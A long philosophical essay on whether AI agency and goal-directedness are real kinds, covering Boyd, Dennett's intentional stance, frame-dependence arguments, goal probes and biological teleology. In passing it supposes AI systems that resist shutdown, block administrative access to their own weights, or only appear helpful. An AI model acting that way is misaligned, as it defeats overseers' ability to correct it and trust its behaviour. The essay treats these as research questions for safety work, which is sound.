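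This explains why people might feel that agency is a further fact even if it isn't one, but it doesn't show that there is no such fact. One reader of *Neural Categories* pointed out that features seldom go together by accident. If one geological process produces bleggs and another produces rubes, someone who asks whether an object is really a blegg could be asking which process made it, and that question has a true answer. The features cats share have a common cause of this kind in their DNA. But network 2 can predict well even when nothing in the world corresponds to its central node, so the usefulness of the word "agent" doesn't show that the features agents share have a common cause.

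People arguing about a label can also discover a trait that nobody had listed. Another reader noted that astronomers could still ask whether Pluto had cleared its neighbourhood of other objects.

### Clusters with and without a cause

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but there is neither when a child throws a ball against a wall. Patience has rules but no opponent. Each game resembles some of the others, but they do not all share any one feature. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance, because relatives are alike in the same way, with some sharing a nose and others a way of walking.

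In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd described another kind of cluster, in which some causal mechanism tends to keep the properties together. He called it a homeostatic property cluster, and biological species were his favourite examples. Tigers typically have stripes and four legs, and eat meat. A tiger could be born without stripes or lose a leg and still be a tiger, so neither is a defining property. But tigers share ancestors and interbreed, which keeps the properties together, so a zoologist who sees some of them can reasonably expect the rest.

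The two ideas are easy to confuse, and in *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) thought that Boyd himself had confused them. Hacking praised Boyd's theory as the best recent work on natural kinds, which are roughly categories that reflect real divisions in nature. But he pointed out that Wittgenstein had deliberately contrasted family-resemblance words with words such as the names of species. He also conjectured that many family-resemblance words rely on social factors to group the things they cover.

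Boyd's position lies between two extremes that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes. Essentialists hold that each natural kind has a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for membership. Thoroughgoing conventionalists may deny that the world contains any natural sameness or difference. In Boyd's account, tigers have no defining property, but they would form a real group even if nobody had ever named them.

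Agency could therefore be a real feature of the world even if it has no formal core. It might be a loose family, like games, or a cluster of traits that occur together because of an underlying cause, like the traits of tigers. Ngo's comparison of agency with tables and democracy suggests a loose family, but his argument is equally compatible with a cluster like Boyd's.

The difference matters for his plan to train away traits that add danger but little capability. If the traits are only loosely related, engineers could remove long-term planning and expect the others to stay much as they were. But if a mechanism keeps the traits together, planning might return after it is removed, or other traits might disappear with it. Training on long, difficult tasks could be such a mechanism, since it may reward planning, flexibility and persistence together. Engineers might then do better to change the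 tasks than to suppress one trait.

Other philosophers have questioned the role of the mechanism. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that causal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of classification Boyd had in mind, and that the stability of the cluster matters instead. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, holds that Boyd's clusters explain what some natural kinds consist of but don't define natural kinds in general. Slater's version would be easier to apply to AI, because researchers could check whether the traits stay together across many systems without knowing why. But they would still want to know the cause in order to separate the traits.

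### Agency as a summary of other facts

In a 2026 post, the philosopher S. J. Beard argued that agency is a construct people use to make sense of complicated behaviour, not a natural kind. Beard traced the idea to Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. If a machine made an exact copy of a woman and destroyed the original, the copy would have her memories, character and plans, but a new body. Parfit thought that once we know all this, there is no further fact about whether the copy is really her. On his view, calling someone the same person summarises other facts, and in unusual cases the summary can break down.

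Beard thinks agency works the same way. When we investigate a system's agency, we really want to understand how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" is a convenient summary of this when people deal with one another, but it may mislead them about AI.

*Conceptual Engineering*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives an example of two groups classifying soil. Gardeners care whether soil is mostly clay or sand, while artists who work with earth care about its colour. If clay were always dark and sand always light, both groups could use the same two names without noticing that they meant different things by them. But they would give a pale clay different names. Similarly, planning, self-awareness and lasting goals usually occur together in people, so people have rarely had to decide which of these makes someone an agent. AI systems may force that decision by having some of these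 traits without the others.

Beard mainly worries about treating agents as a fundamentally different type of thing and assuming that a "real" agent maximises a utility function. People and current AI systems then look like imperfect versions of this ideal, and it seems natural to expect advanced AI to move closer to it. Beard also disputes the argument that agents must maximise a utility function to avoid exploitation. Beard prefers to see agency as built from other things, such as modelling oneself and maintaining a boundary with the outside world, which could continue to develop without leading to any such ideal.

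A reader named Edward asked which notion of natural kind Beard had in mind. On a view associated with W. V. Quine, a concept can qualify by being useful in science, so agency has as good a claim as various concepts in biology. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* cites Quine and Boyd for the idea that natural kind categories track real similarities and support valid inductive inferences. Beard replied that a natural kind needs a clear boundary, or a clear property that its members have to some extent, and doubted that agency has either. Beard also conceded that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind, because our interests influence which boundaries seem clear.

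Beard's standard is so demanding that many species might fail it too, since they have blurred boundaries and no defining trait. Yet biologists learn a great deal from studying them. On the Quinean view, it matters more whether knowing some of a system's traits helps us predict the others. Researchers have to study actual systems to find that out, and the comparison with Parfit is of little help.

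Another reader, Jason, thought that Beard's criticism of strict utility maximisers did not undermine the looser idea of a goal-driven system. Beard agreed that the looser idea is useful for thinking about how AI might go wrong but was wary of using it to predict what AI will be like. Beard recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to think of enriched uranium as a mule trying to kick them. The advice was useful, and describing uranium this way did not change it. But descriptions of AI systems as goal-directed may end up in their training data or affect how developers train them, and so help make the systems goal-directed. Hacking had noticed that people also change in response to how others classify them, which was one of his reasons for not treating categories of people as just like natural kinds.

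### Designing a concept

Ngo thought academic philosophers were moving towards his approach under the name "conceptual engineering", which aims to improve concepts and not just report how people use them. Thomasson, in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, observes that philosophers since Socrates have tended to speak as if they were discovering things about the world. A conceptual engineer instead asks what a concept is for and whether a different one would serve that purpose better.

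Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one, was an important forerunner. The new concept should also be more fruitful, and similar enough to the old one to take over the relevant uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* adds that simplicity decides between candidates that otherwise do equally well. Carnap's examples included the biologist's concept of a fish, which excludes whales although many people once counted them as fish. It is more fruitful because biologists can say more that is true of all fish when whales are excluded. De Benedetto (2023) emphasises that how exact a concept needs to be depends on the task, which distinguishes explication from most kinds of conceptual analysis.

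Explication supports Ngo's view that a definition of agency should suit its purpose, but not his doubts about formal definitions. Carnap wanted exact concepts such as temperature, another of his examples. But he allowed that some psychological concepts might have no adequate numerical version. In those cases, he thought it better to look for a fruitful way to classify things or compare how much of the property they have.

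Conceptual engineers have had a version of the dispute between Shimi and Kokotajlo. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, David Chalmers looked up definitions of engineering, applied them to concepts, and concluded that conceptual engineering means designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. *Conceptual Engineering* objects that an engineer would have started from the problem to be solved.

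P. F. Strawson raised a more serious objection to Carnap in 1963. He argued that someone who replaces a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original philosophical problem. *The Old Problem Problem* holds that no one has yet dealt with this objection in a fully satisfactory way. It matters little for AI risk, since a researcher who works backward only needs a definition that picks out the systems that would resist shutdown. But someone might ask whether an AI has goals of its own because the answer could affect how we ought to treat it. A definition designed around shutdown might not help her answer that question.

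### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, works out an account of this kind in detail. He describes each system's agency as a point in a space with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means that there are states the system aims for in many situations and keeps up when something disturbs them. Bacteria have it, but pocket calculators don't. A high level requires the system to choose actions by calculating the value of their outcomes, and not from habit.
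- Autonomy is the extent to which the system functions without outside intervention. A minimally autonomous system can start its own activity. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the extent to which the system's goal-directed behaviour affects the world without anyone else's help. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, is an agent with little efficacy.
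- Planning is the long-term planning on Chan and colleagues' list. Even a minimal level requires the system to have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and revise or endorse them as a result.

He argues that no single dimension can serve every purpose people have for a theory of agency. He considers the first four dimensions relevant to whether an AI might seek power, and is unsure about intentionality. But intentionality may matter a great deal to whether an AI deserves moral consideration, since reflecting on its interests and endorsing them might be what makes them count morally.

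Dung, however, treats one dimension, minimal goal-directedness, as necessary for any score above zero on the others. A robot that chose its movements at random might move by itself and affect the world, but Dung thinks its behaviour would have no systematic purpose. It follows that minimal goal-directedness is the defining property of agency. A system is an agent exactly when it has this property, and the other dimensions describe what sort of agent it is. Dung explains the property in Dennett's terms, by whether attributing goals to a system is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling it.

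Systems are also harder to compare if agency is a cluster of traits. On Dung's account, system A has higher agency than system B if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts its own activity and can knock a cup off a table, whereas a language model without tools waits for a prompt and only produces text. But if the language model can plan further ahead than the cat, neither has higher agency overall.

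How often this happens depends on how closely the traits go together. Suppose we pick two systems at random, no scores are tied, and the five dimensions vary independently. The probability that the first system scores higher on all five is (1/2)^5, and the same is true of the second, so the probability that one of them has higher agency is

2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16.

In the other 15 cases out of 16, neither system is more agentic than the other. But if all five dimensions always rise and fall together, any two systems can be ranked. A cluster can therefore give something close to a single scale if its traits correlate strongly.

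Even without such a scale, an engineer can often tell whether she has made a system less agentic. If she shortens its planning horizon and changes nothing else, it scores lower on one dimension and the same on the rest. If she also lets it run without supervision, she has to decide how much each change matters. Doctors similarly combine age, blood pressure and cholesterol into one score, weighting each by how well it predicts a heart attack, without assuming that the score measures some further property of the patient. Researchers could likewise weight the traits of agency by how much each contributes to power-seeking, but they would need different weights for a different question, such as moral status.

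### What Shimi gave up and what he kept

Shimi accepted much of Ngo's criticism. He wrote that his distinction between forward and backward approaches had "felt shakier by the day" and that Ngo's comment had put an end to it. He agreed that philosophers should choose definitions for their usefulness, and said he usually thought of definitions that way. He thought researchers were still on the third of Ngo's four steps, because they didn't yet understand the dangerous traits well enough to design training that would prevent them.

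Shimi still expected goal-directedness to have a core that researchers could find first and then fit to different uses, as Halpern had done with knowledge. He suspected that this was a source of his disagreement with Ngo. If such a core exists, it needn't match everything people call an agent. It might be a mechanism that keeps the traits together, as in Boyd's account, or an exact concept that replaces the ordinary one, as in Carnap's, but Shimi didn't specify which.

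## Agency as relative to the observer's description

Agency might depend partly on who is describing the system. "Is it an agent?" would then be like "Is it moving?", which has no answer without a frame of reference. Beard came close to this view by treating "agent" as a convenient summary. Shimi and Ngo both looked for something in the system itself, though Shimi expected goal-directedness to have a core and Ngo expected a cluster of traits.

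### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that beliefs are objective, but that an observer can detect them only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, and can confirm them only by seeing how well that strategy works. His position draws on two opposing views, one that having a belief is a fact about what is inside a person, like having a virus, and the other that it depends on who is judging, like having style. His argument also covers desires, and therefore goals.

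Daniel Dennett compared three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she expects a pot left on the stove to burn. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as its maker intended, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, this prediction fails and the observer has to return to the physical stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given what it has had the chance to learn, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

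In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so an observer who assumes that a program wants to win can rule out most of the rest.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and nothing more is needed. This criterion seems to attribute beliefs and goals to too many things. Dennett considered the lectern in his lecture room, which could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone offering it already knows that and chooses the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power. The same test helps with the triviality problem. A utility function that rewards a broken thermostat for its exact clicks also adds no predictive power, because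 nobody can write it without first knowing what the clicks will be.

A working thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett didn't try to exclude it. He called it a degenerate case that differs from a person only in degree, though very greatly. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, under which talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. A cat might scratch at the kitchen door, climb in through the window, or follow whoever is carrying the fish, and "it wants the fish" unites all three. A thermostat does the same thing every time, so a simple mechanical description covers all its behavior.

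### Why the patterns are real

If agency depends on prediction, it might seem to depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would never need to mention what anybody wanted, so perhaps people have goals only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real regularity, however accurate their predictions. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. They could predict this without noticing that many other movements, by many other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would work is an objective fact.

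Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea of a pattern more exact. He printed 900 dots in alternating blocks of black and white, then corrupted some of them at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Someone who has noticed the blocks can describe them in a few words and then list the exceptions. If a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes on average about

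900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

With 1% of the dots wrong, this is about 73 bits. With 25% wrong it is about 730, still fewer than the full 900 needed with 50% wrong. In Dennett's view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Creatures with different senses might easily see real patterns that people miss.

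He then applied this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens, yet some enormous arrangements of cells can carry out any computation, including playing chess. An observer who recognised such a chess player could often predict what the grid would do next by thinking of a good move. Otherwise she would have to apply the rule to a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Predicting from good moves sometimes fails, because the player may blunder, but it saves a vast amount of work. So a description in terms of goals can capture something real even where a complete mechanical description exists and no individual cell has goals.

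*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting a system with the intentional stance is different from finding the causal mechanisms behind its behaviour. Dennett had discussed a similar worry. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw more people into a restaurant in New York than into one in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect how many come in more than changing the colour of its letters. The belief it produces therefore has an effect that experiments can test. This is a good reason to include beliefs and goals in causal explanations, but an engineer who wanted to remove a goal from an AI system would still need to know the mechanism.

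### The choices in a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame. It adapts a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, and takes agency to require four properties: individuality (a boundary between the system and its surroundings), being the source of its own actions, normativity (a goal or norm that regulates what it does), and adaptivity (adjusting its behaviour in light of the goal). The paper argues that determining whether a system has any of these properties requires first making an arbitrary choice. A reference frame is a set of these choices, one for each property.

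The boundary is the easiest to illustrate. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who may treat it as part of herself or her surroundings depending on what she is doing. Abel and colleagues note that one can also draw a thermostat's boundary in several ways. The table shows three of them.

| Inside the boundary | What comes in | What goes out | How the system looks |
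|---|---|---|---|
| The switch alone | Current from the sensor circuit | Current to the boiler | Its surroundings push it around |
| The sensor, target setting and switch | The room's temperature | A signal to the boiler | It compares the room with a target and corrects the difference |
| All of these, the boiler and the room | The weather outside | Heat that escapes through the walls | It keeps its own temperature steady, rather as a mammal does |

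The switch alone is a poor candidate for an agent. Abel and colleagues compare a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings, and the switch is more like the wall. With the second boundary, the thermostat is the source of its signals and has the goal that most people would attribute to it. If we also include the person who adjusts the dial, 20 degrees becomes a means to somebody's comfort rather than a fixed target.

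Even if we settle on the second boundary, whether the thermostat is the source of its own actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged. Its goal might be to keep the room at 20 degrees or to click exactly as it does. Its behaviour is also optimal for a function that assigns zero reward to every outcome, as is every other behaviour. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, and this principle is part of the frame. Whether the thermostat is adaptive depends on whether a change in output is enough, since it responds to cold but its rule stays the same.

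The choice of boundary is one of the less troubling ones. The switch and the whole thermostat are different objects, so one can be an agent and the other not, just as an engine can weigh less than the car around it. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. But their point about adaptation seems to be about what the word "adaptive" means, since two people who use it differently can agree on everything the thermostat does and would do. If that kind of difference made agency depend on a frame, height would depend on one too, because people have to decide whether to include shoes when they measure it.

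The choice of goal is a more serious problem because people can agree on what "goal" means and still attribute different goals to the same behaviour. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

### Mice, cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by looking for cases where existing measures fail. They mainly criticise the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour. In one case, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. The measure gives both 0, which MacDermott and colleagues interpret as no goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could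 get in that maze, so one could equally say that every mouse is as directed towards the cheese as it could be.

In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole then depends on how we model its choices. If the model includes only where the mouse finishes, its choices make no difference and it scores 0. But if the model also includes arrival time, and one route is shorter, a mouse that always takes the shorter route scores above 0 for the goal of arriving early.

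These cases are problems for any measure based on only one environment. But an experimenter can change the environment, so the cases don't show that there is nothing to measure. If she puts cheese in the empty maze, a mouse that was looking for cheese will probably go to it, while a mouse that was wandering may not.

Deciding how finely to specify a goal is harder. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. A mouse that has only ever encountered cheddar might want cheddar or any cheese, and might want it now or be content to save it for later. Each further condition creates a new goal, and several goals will predict any given behaviour equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard consider it highly impractical, outside toy examples, to define goals precisely enough to avoid this ambiguity.

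That seems right, but a goal can be imprecise without being subjective. Their parallel case is a language model that tries to block "sudo" access (full administrative control) to its own weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds. An engineer would need to know whether the model would block her as well as intruders. She could test that in a simulation without settling every detail of its goal.

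### What a failed probe shows

If a system's behaviour leaves its goal uncertain, looking inside the system might help. Researchers often do this with a probe, a second program trained to predict some fact about a network from its internal numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard raise two objections. First, different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms (multiple realizability), so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that knows only that it is searching for something yellow may still be searching for cheese, because of the world it lives in.

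Dennett similarly pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. But this makes the goal depend on the system's surroundings rather than on the observer, since two observers can agree about what the mechanism is connected to.

To test whether probes can find goals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort artificial data points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate, but the points were distributed differently in each. They trained probes on the raw weights of some of these networks, then tested whether the probes could identify which task each remaining network had learned. Neither a simple linear probe nor a more flexible one did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the probes' biases may be responsible, but suspect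 the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

These probes, trained on at most 1,000 networks, couldn't recover the task from the weights, but this doesn't show that the information was absent. The weights determine how a network sorts any point, so one can identify the task by running the network on data from each task and seeing which it sorts correctly, unless the same rule solves both. The difficulty may be that many sets of weights do the same thing. For example, one can rearrange ten units in a network's hidden layer in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways without changing its answers. A probe that reads the weights in a fixed order would have to learn to ignore these differences.

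The result also gives little evidence about other kinds of probe. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the approach of Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained their probes on activations, the values a network produces as it processes an input. The experimenters chose the task of sorting points, so in Ngo's terms it was a design objective, and nothing suggests that the networks had goals of their own.

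Even if a much better search found no goals inside a system, the pattern in its behaviour would remain. Dennett separated the claim that the intentional stance reveals a real pattern in what people do from the claim that a matching pattern in their brains produces it. He thought the evidence for the first was overwhelming but the second might turn out to be false. A failed search therefore counts against definitions that require an explicitly represented goal, but is little evidence against behavioural definitions. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to find dangerous goals by inspection.

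### Whether "relative" means "subjective"

Once a researcher has fixed the goal, the causal model and the system's policy, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a definite score. Velocity similarly depends on a choice of frame. A passenger walking forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and everyone who chooses the same frame will get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard are right to deny that the measure describes the system alone, but it can still be objective in the sense that independent observers who make the same choices would agree on the score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in appropriate settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

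The comparison with velocity is imperfect. Velocities are easy to convert, because anyone who knows the train's speed can add 30, but no such rule converts a score for one goal into a score for another. The heater stuck on in the earlier example scored 0 for keeping the room comfortable and 0.69 for making it hot, and neither score can be calculated from the other.

The other difference supports the objective view. Physics treats all steadily moving frames as equally good, but some descriptions of a system as an agent predict much better than others. Dennett observed that a sailor off Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart is accurate. Similarly, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing between frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they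 leave open how to do it. If this works, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary.

But two interpretations may sometimes predict equally well. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed because rival interpretations can make different predictions. Suppose two observers each make 100 predictions about a colleague. They agree on 90, of which 85 are right. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right on 5, so both are right 90% of the time. If neither could use their mistakes to improve, Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which observer had found the colleague's real beliefs and desires. This is a real but limited concession to relativism, because most interpretations would predict far less accurately than either.

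Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), go further than Dennett. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give a system, rather than a quantity the system has, and that this status can vary with the observer and the situation. For this reason, they reject Chan and colleagues' talk of "increasing agency". They also warn that calling AI systems agents can help companies shift blame onto their products. That is a good reason to study how people use the word, but it doesn't answer the engineer's question of whether a system will resist shutdown, because the answer doesn't depend on the status people have given the system.

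### Predicting unfamiliar systems

Ngo agreed with Dennett that calling something an agent is a modelling choice that makes sense only at certain levels of abstraction. But he objected that the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows what goals a system is likely to have. Dennett's own instructions support this objection. They tell the observer to attribute the desires that the system ought to have. For people, she can start with survival, comfort and food, and for a thermostat, she can ask what it is for. Neither method helps much with a new kind of neural network that has a trillion parameters. Testing the network may not identify its goals either, since a system that aims to help and one that aims only to look helpful can produce the same results.

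*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett's position for AI safety researchers, argues that people should ask how much sense it makes to treat AI systems as agents instead of asking whether they are agents. In a comment raising a related objection, Shah agreed that the stance explains what people mean by agency but denied that it could support an argument about AI risk by itself, because such arguments involve predicting behaviour in circumstances that nobody has yet observed.

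Chris Leong, another commenter, gave the example of a metal ball that a person moves with a magnet. The ball may seem to chase things and avoid obstacles, so the stance predicts it well, but nothing inside the ball has goals or weighs alternatives. Someone who drew the boundary around the ball would be badly surprised when the magnet was taken away. Drawing the boundary around the ball, the magnet and the person would give better predictions, but an observer has to know about the magnet to do that.

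In reply to Shah, jbkjr proposed that an intentional description should have to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. Justifying such a description would require further assumptions about the system's internal design and what its training tends to produce. Shah agreed.

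## Earlier attempts to define goal-directedness in biology and philosophy

Biologists and philosophers have been trying to define goal-directedness since the 1940s, long before anyone used the idea in arguments about AI risk. They wanted to know what a falcon chasing its prey, a kidney regulating the blood and a heat-seeking missile have in common. Their work is relevant to the dispute between Shimi and Ngo because, if goal-directedness has a definable core, eighty years of research should have brought us closer to it.

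### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to close the gap between its current state and a target. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) concluded in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour in general. An early account of the field, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, adds that information travels round the loop and that energy does not matter, so the same description fits organisms and machines.

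Suppose a homing missile points 8 degrees to the right of its target. At each step it measures its error and turns back by *k* times that amount, so that

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

If *k* is 0.5, the missile corrects half its error at each step, and the error shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1. The missile responds only to the angle it measures now, not to a future event, even though it seems drawn towards one. If *k* is 2.5, it corrects by two and a half times the error, which goes from 8 degrees to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that a machine could overshoot like this and never recover. Such a machine still seems to be aiming at something, so it is hard to define a goal as whatever a system reaches.

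The feedback account does not depend on what a system's designer wanted. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 remark that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's intentions. Hubinger and colleagues had the same worry about trained AI systems.

Feedback alone is not enough to define goal-directedness, however, because a system can pursue something that no longer exists. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up, when no signal from the stream can be guiding it. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback made goal-directed processes more precise but was not what made them goal-directed.

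### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Later philosophers looked for the patterns of behaviour that feedback and similar mechanisms produce. R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. This criterion excludes a falling stone that happens to land on a beetle, since the stone would have missed if it had fallen from somewhere else.

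Plasticity alone is too broad a criterion for goal-directedness. On a toy railway where every track leads to the same station, a train reaches the station from any starting point on the tracks, but it does nothing to get back on if it derails. A second condition, persistence, excludes the train by requiring a system to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise stop it from reaching the outcome. A hunting falcon meets both conditions because it can start its pursuit anywhere in a field and changes course when its prey does.

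A marble in a bowl passes them too. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone pushes it away. Few people would say that the marble has a goal, so the philosopher Ernest Nagel added a third condition, which he took from Gerd Sommerhoff. The things that the system coordinates must be independent of each other, apart from the mechanism that coordinates them. For a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, the force pulling it back is about

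F = −mgx / R,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The marble's position fixes the force, so it cannot be off-centre without feeling the pull. A cold room, by contrast, can easily contain a heater that is switched off. It takes a thermostat to make the two match, and so the thermostat passes.

Okasha calls this condition somewhat obscure. One difficulty is that whether a system meets it depends on what we hold fixed. Once an electrician has wired the thermostat, the room's temperature determines the heater's state, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. If we imagine rewiring the thermostat to show that the heater's state could have failed to match the temperature, we can also imagine turning the bowl upside down, so that the marble rolls away from the centre. To exclude the marble, we have to treat the wiring as a mechanism and the bowl as part of the background.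 MacDermott and colleagues similarly complained that the causal definition of agency does not determine which variables are mechanisms.

### The cat at the mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Braithwaite's account had relied on watching similar systems succeed, but this cat fails. If we drop the requirement of success, we can no longer tell what the goal is, because crouching fits a wish for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse in a maze without cheese raises the same problem for a recent measure of goal-directedness in AI.

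Tugby gives a counterexample to one obvious repair, the proposal that the cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one that appeared. Suppose that, if a mouse had come out, the owner would have offered the cat salmon at the same moment. The cat would have ignored the mouse and gone for the salmon, although it had been waiting for a mouse all along.

We could stipulate that the cat's desires stay the same while we imagine the mouse appearing. This solves the salmon case but not other kinds of interference. A bird of prey might keep wounding its victims without killing them because shadows in its territory throw off its aim. Its desires never change, yet what it would do suggests that it only wants to wound. Conversely, Scheffler's cat would pursue cream if cream appeared, so by this test cream is also a goal of its crouching, even though it was crouching only to catch mice.

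The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered another repair, on which the cat would have reached its goal if there had been no obstacles. But nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance. If "obstacle" means anything that prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would have occurred if nothing had prevented it. That is true of every system and every outcome, so this repair brings back the triviality problem.

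A more promising suggestion is to count cases, an idea from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's work on dispositions such as fragility. If a mouse could appear in 1,000 different ways and the cat would catch it in 950 of them, a few cases in which salmon would distract the cat make little difference. Counting cases also allows goal-directedness to come in degrees. But it does not rule out the cream as a goal, because the cat might pursue it just as reliably.

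We can test whether the cat is crouching for a mouse or for cream by changing what crouching achieves. Blocking the hole while the cat watches gives it a reason to leave if it was waiting for a mouse, but doesn't affect its chances of getting cream. If the cat leaves, that is evidence that it was waiting for a mouse. This is similar to the test of Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions change.

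The psychologist Anthony Dickinson arrived at a similar test for animals. He counted an action as goal-directed only if it depends on whether the animal still wants the outcome and whether the action still produces it. In his example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then conditions it to stop valuing the food. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. The experimenter can also make the food depend on a different action and see whether the rat learns to switch. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, since an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action causes which reward.

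These tests come from different fields and were meant for different subjects, so their resemblance is some evidence that goal-directedness has a core. But both tests are much narrower than what Braithwaite and Nagel were trying to define. A thermostat, for example, has plasticity and persistence but fails the causal test.

### Looking for the goal inside

If behaviour leaves the goal uncertain, one can look for it inside the system. Mayr held that a goal-directed process follows an evolved program that encodes the process's endpoint. By a program he mainly meant instructions in DNA, though he allowed that learning could modify some of them. On this view, the salmon has a definite goal even when the stream has dried up, because the program that specifies the goal still exists.

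Nagel objected that a knee reflex is also programmed but does not seem goal-directed. He also pointed out that people judge whether a process has a goal without ever seeing a program. Okasha replies that in the second objection Nagel confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. But Okasha thinks Mayr's view is hard to reconcile with modern genetics, since gene activity depends heavily on the genes' surroundings and DNA is not a fixed set of instructions.

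Okasha considers a representation of the goal the best remaining candidate for a common feature. A system could represent, not necessarily consciously, the state it is aiming for, compare this with its actual state, and act to reduce the difference. This is close to the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, who require an AI system to represent its objective explicitly, and it faces a similar difficulty with simple cases. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations, and Okasha accepts that the idea may not cover a tadpole growing into a frog.

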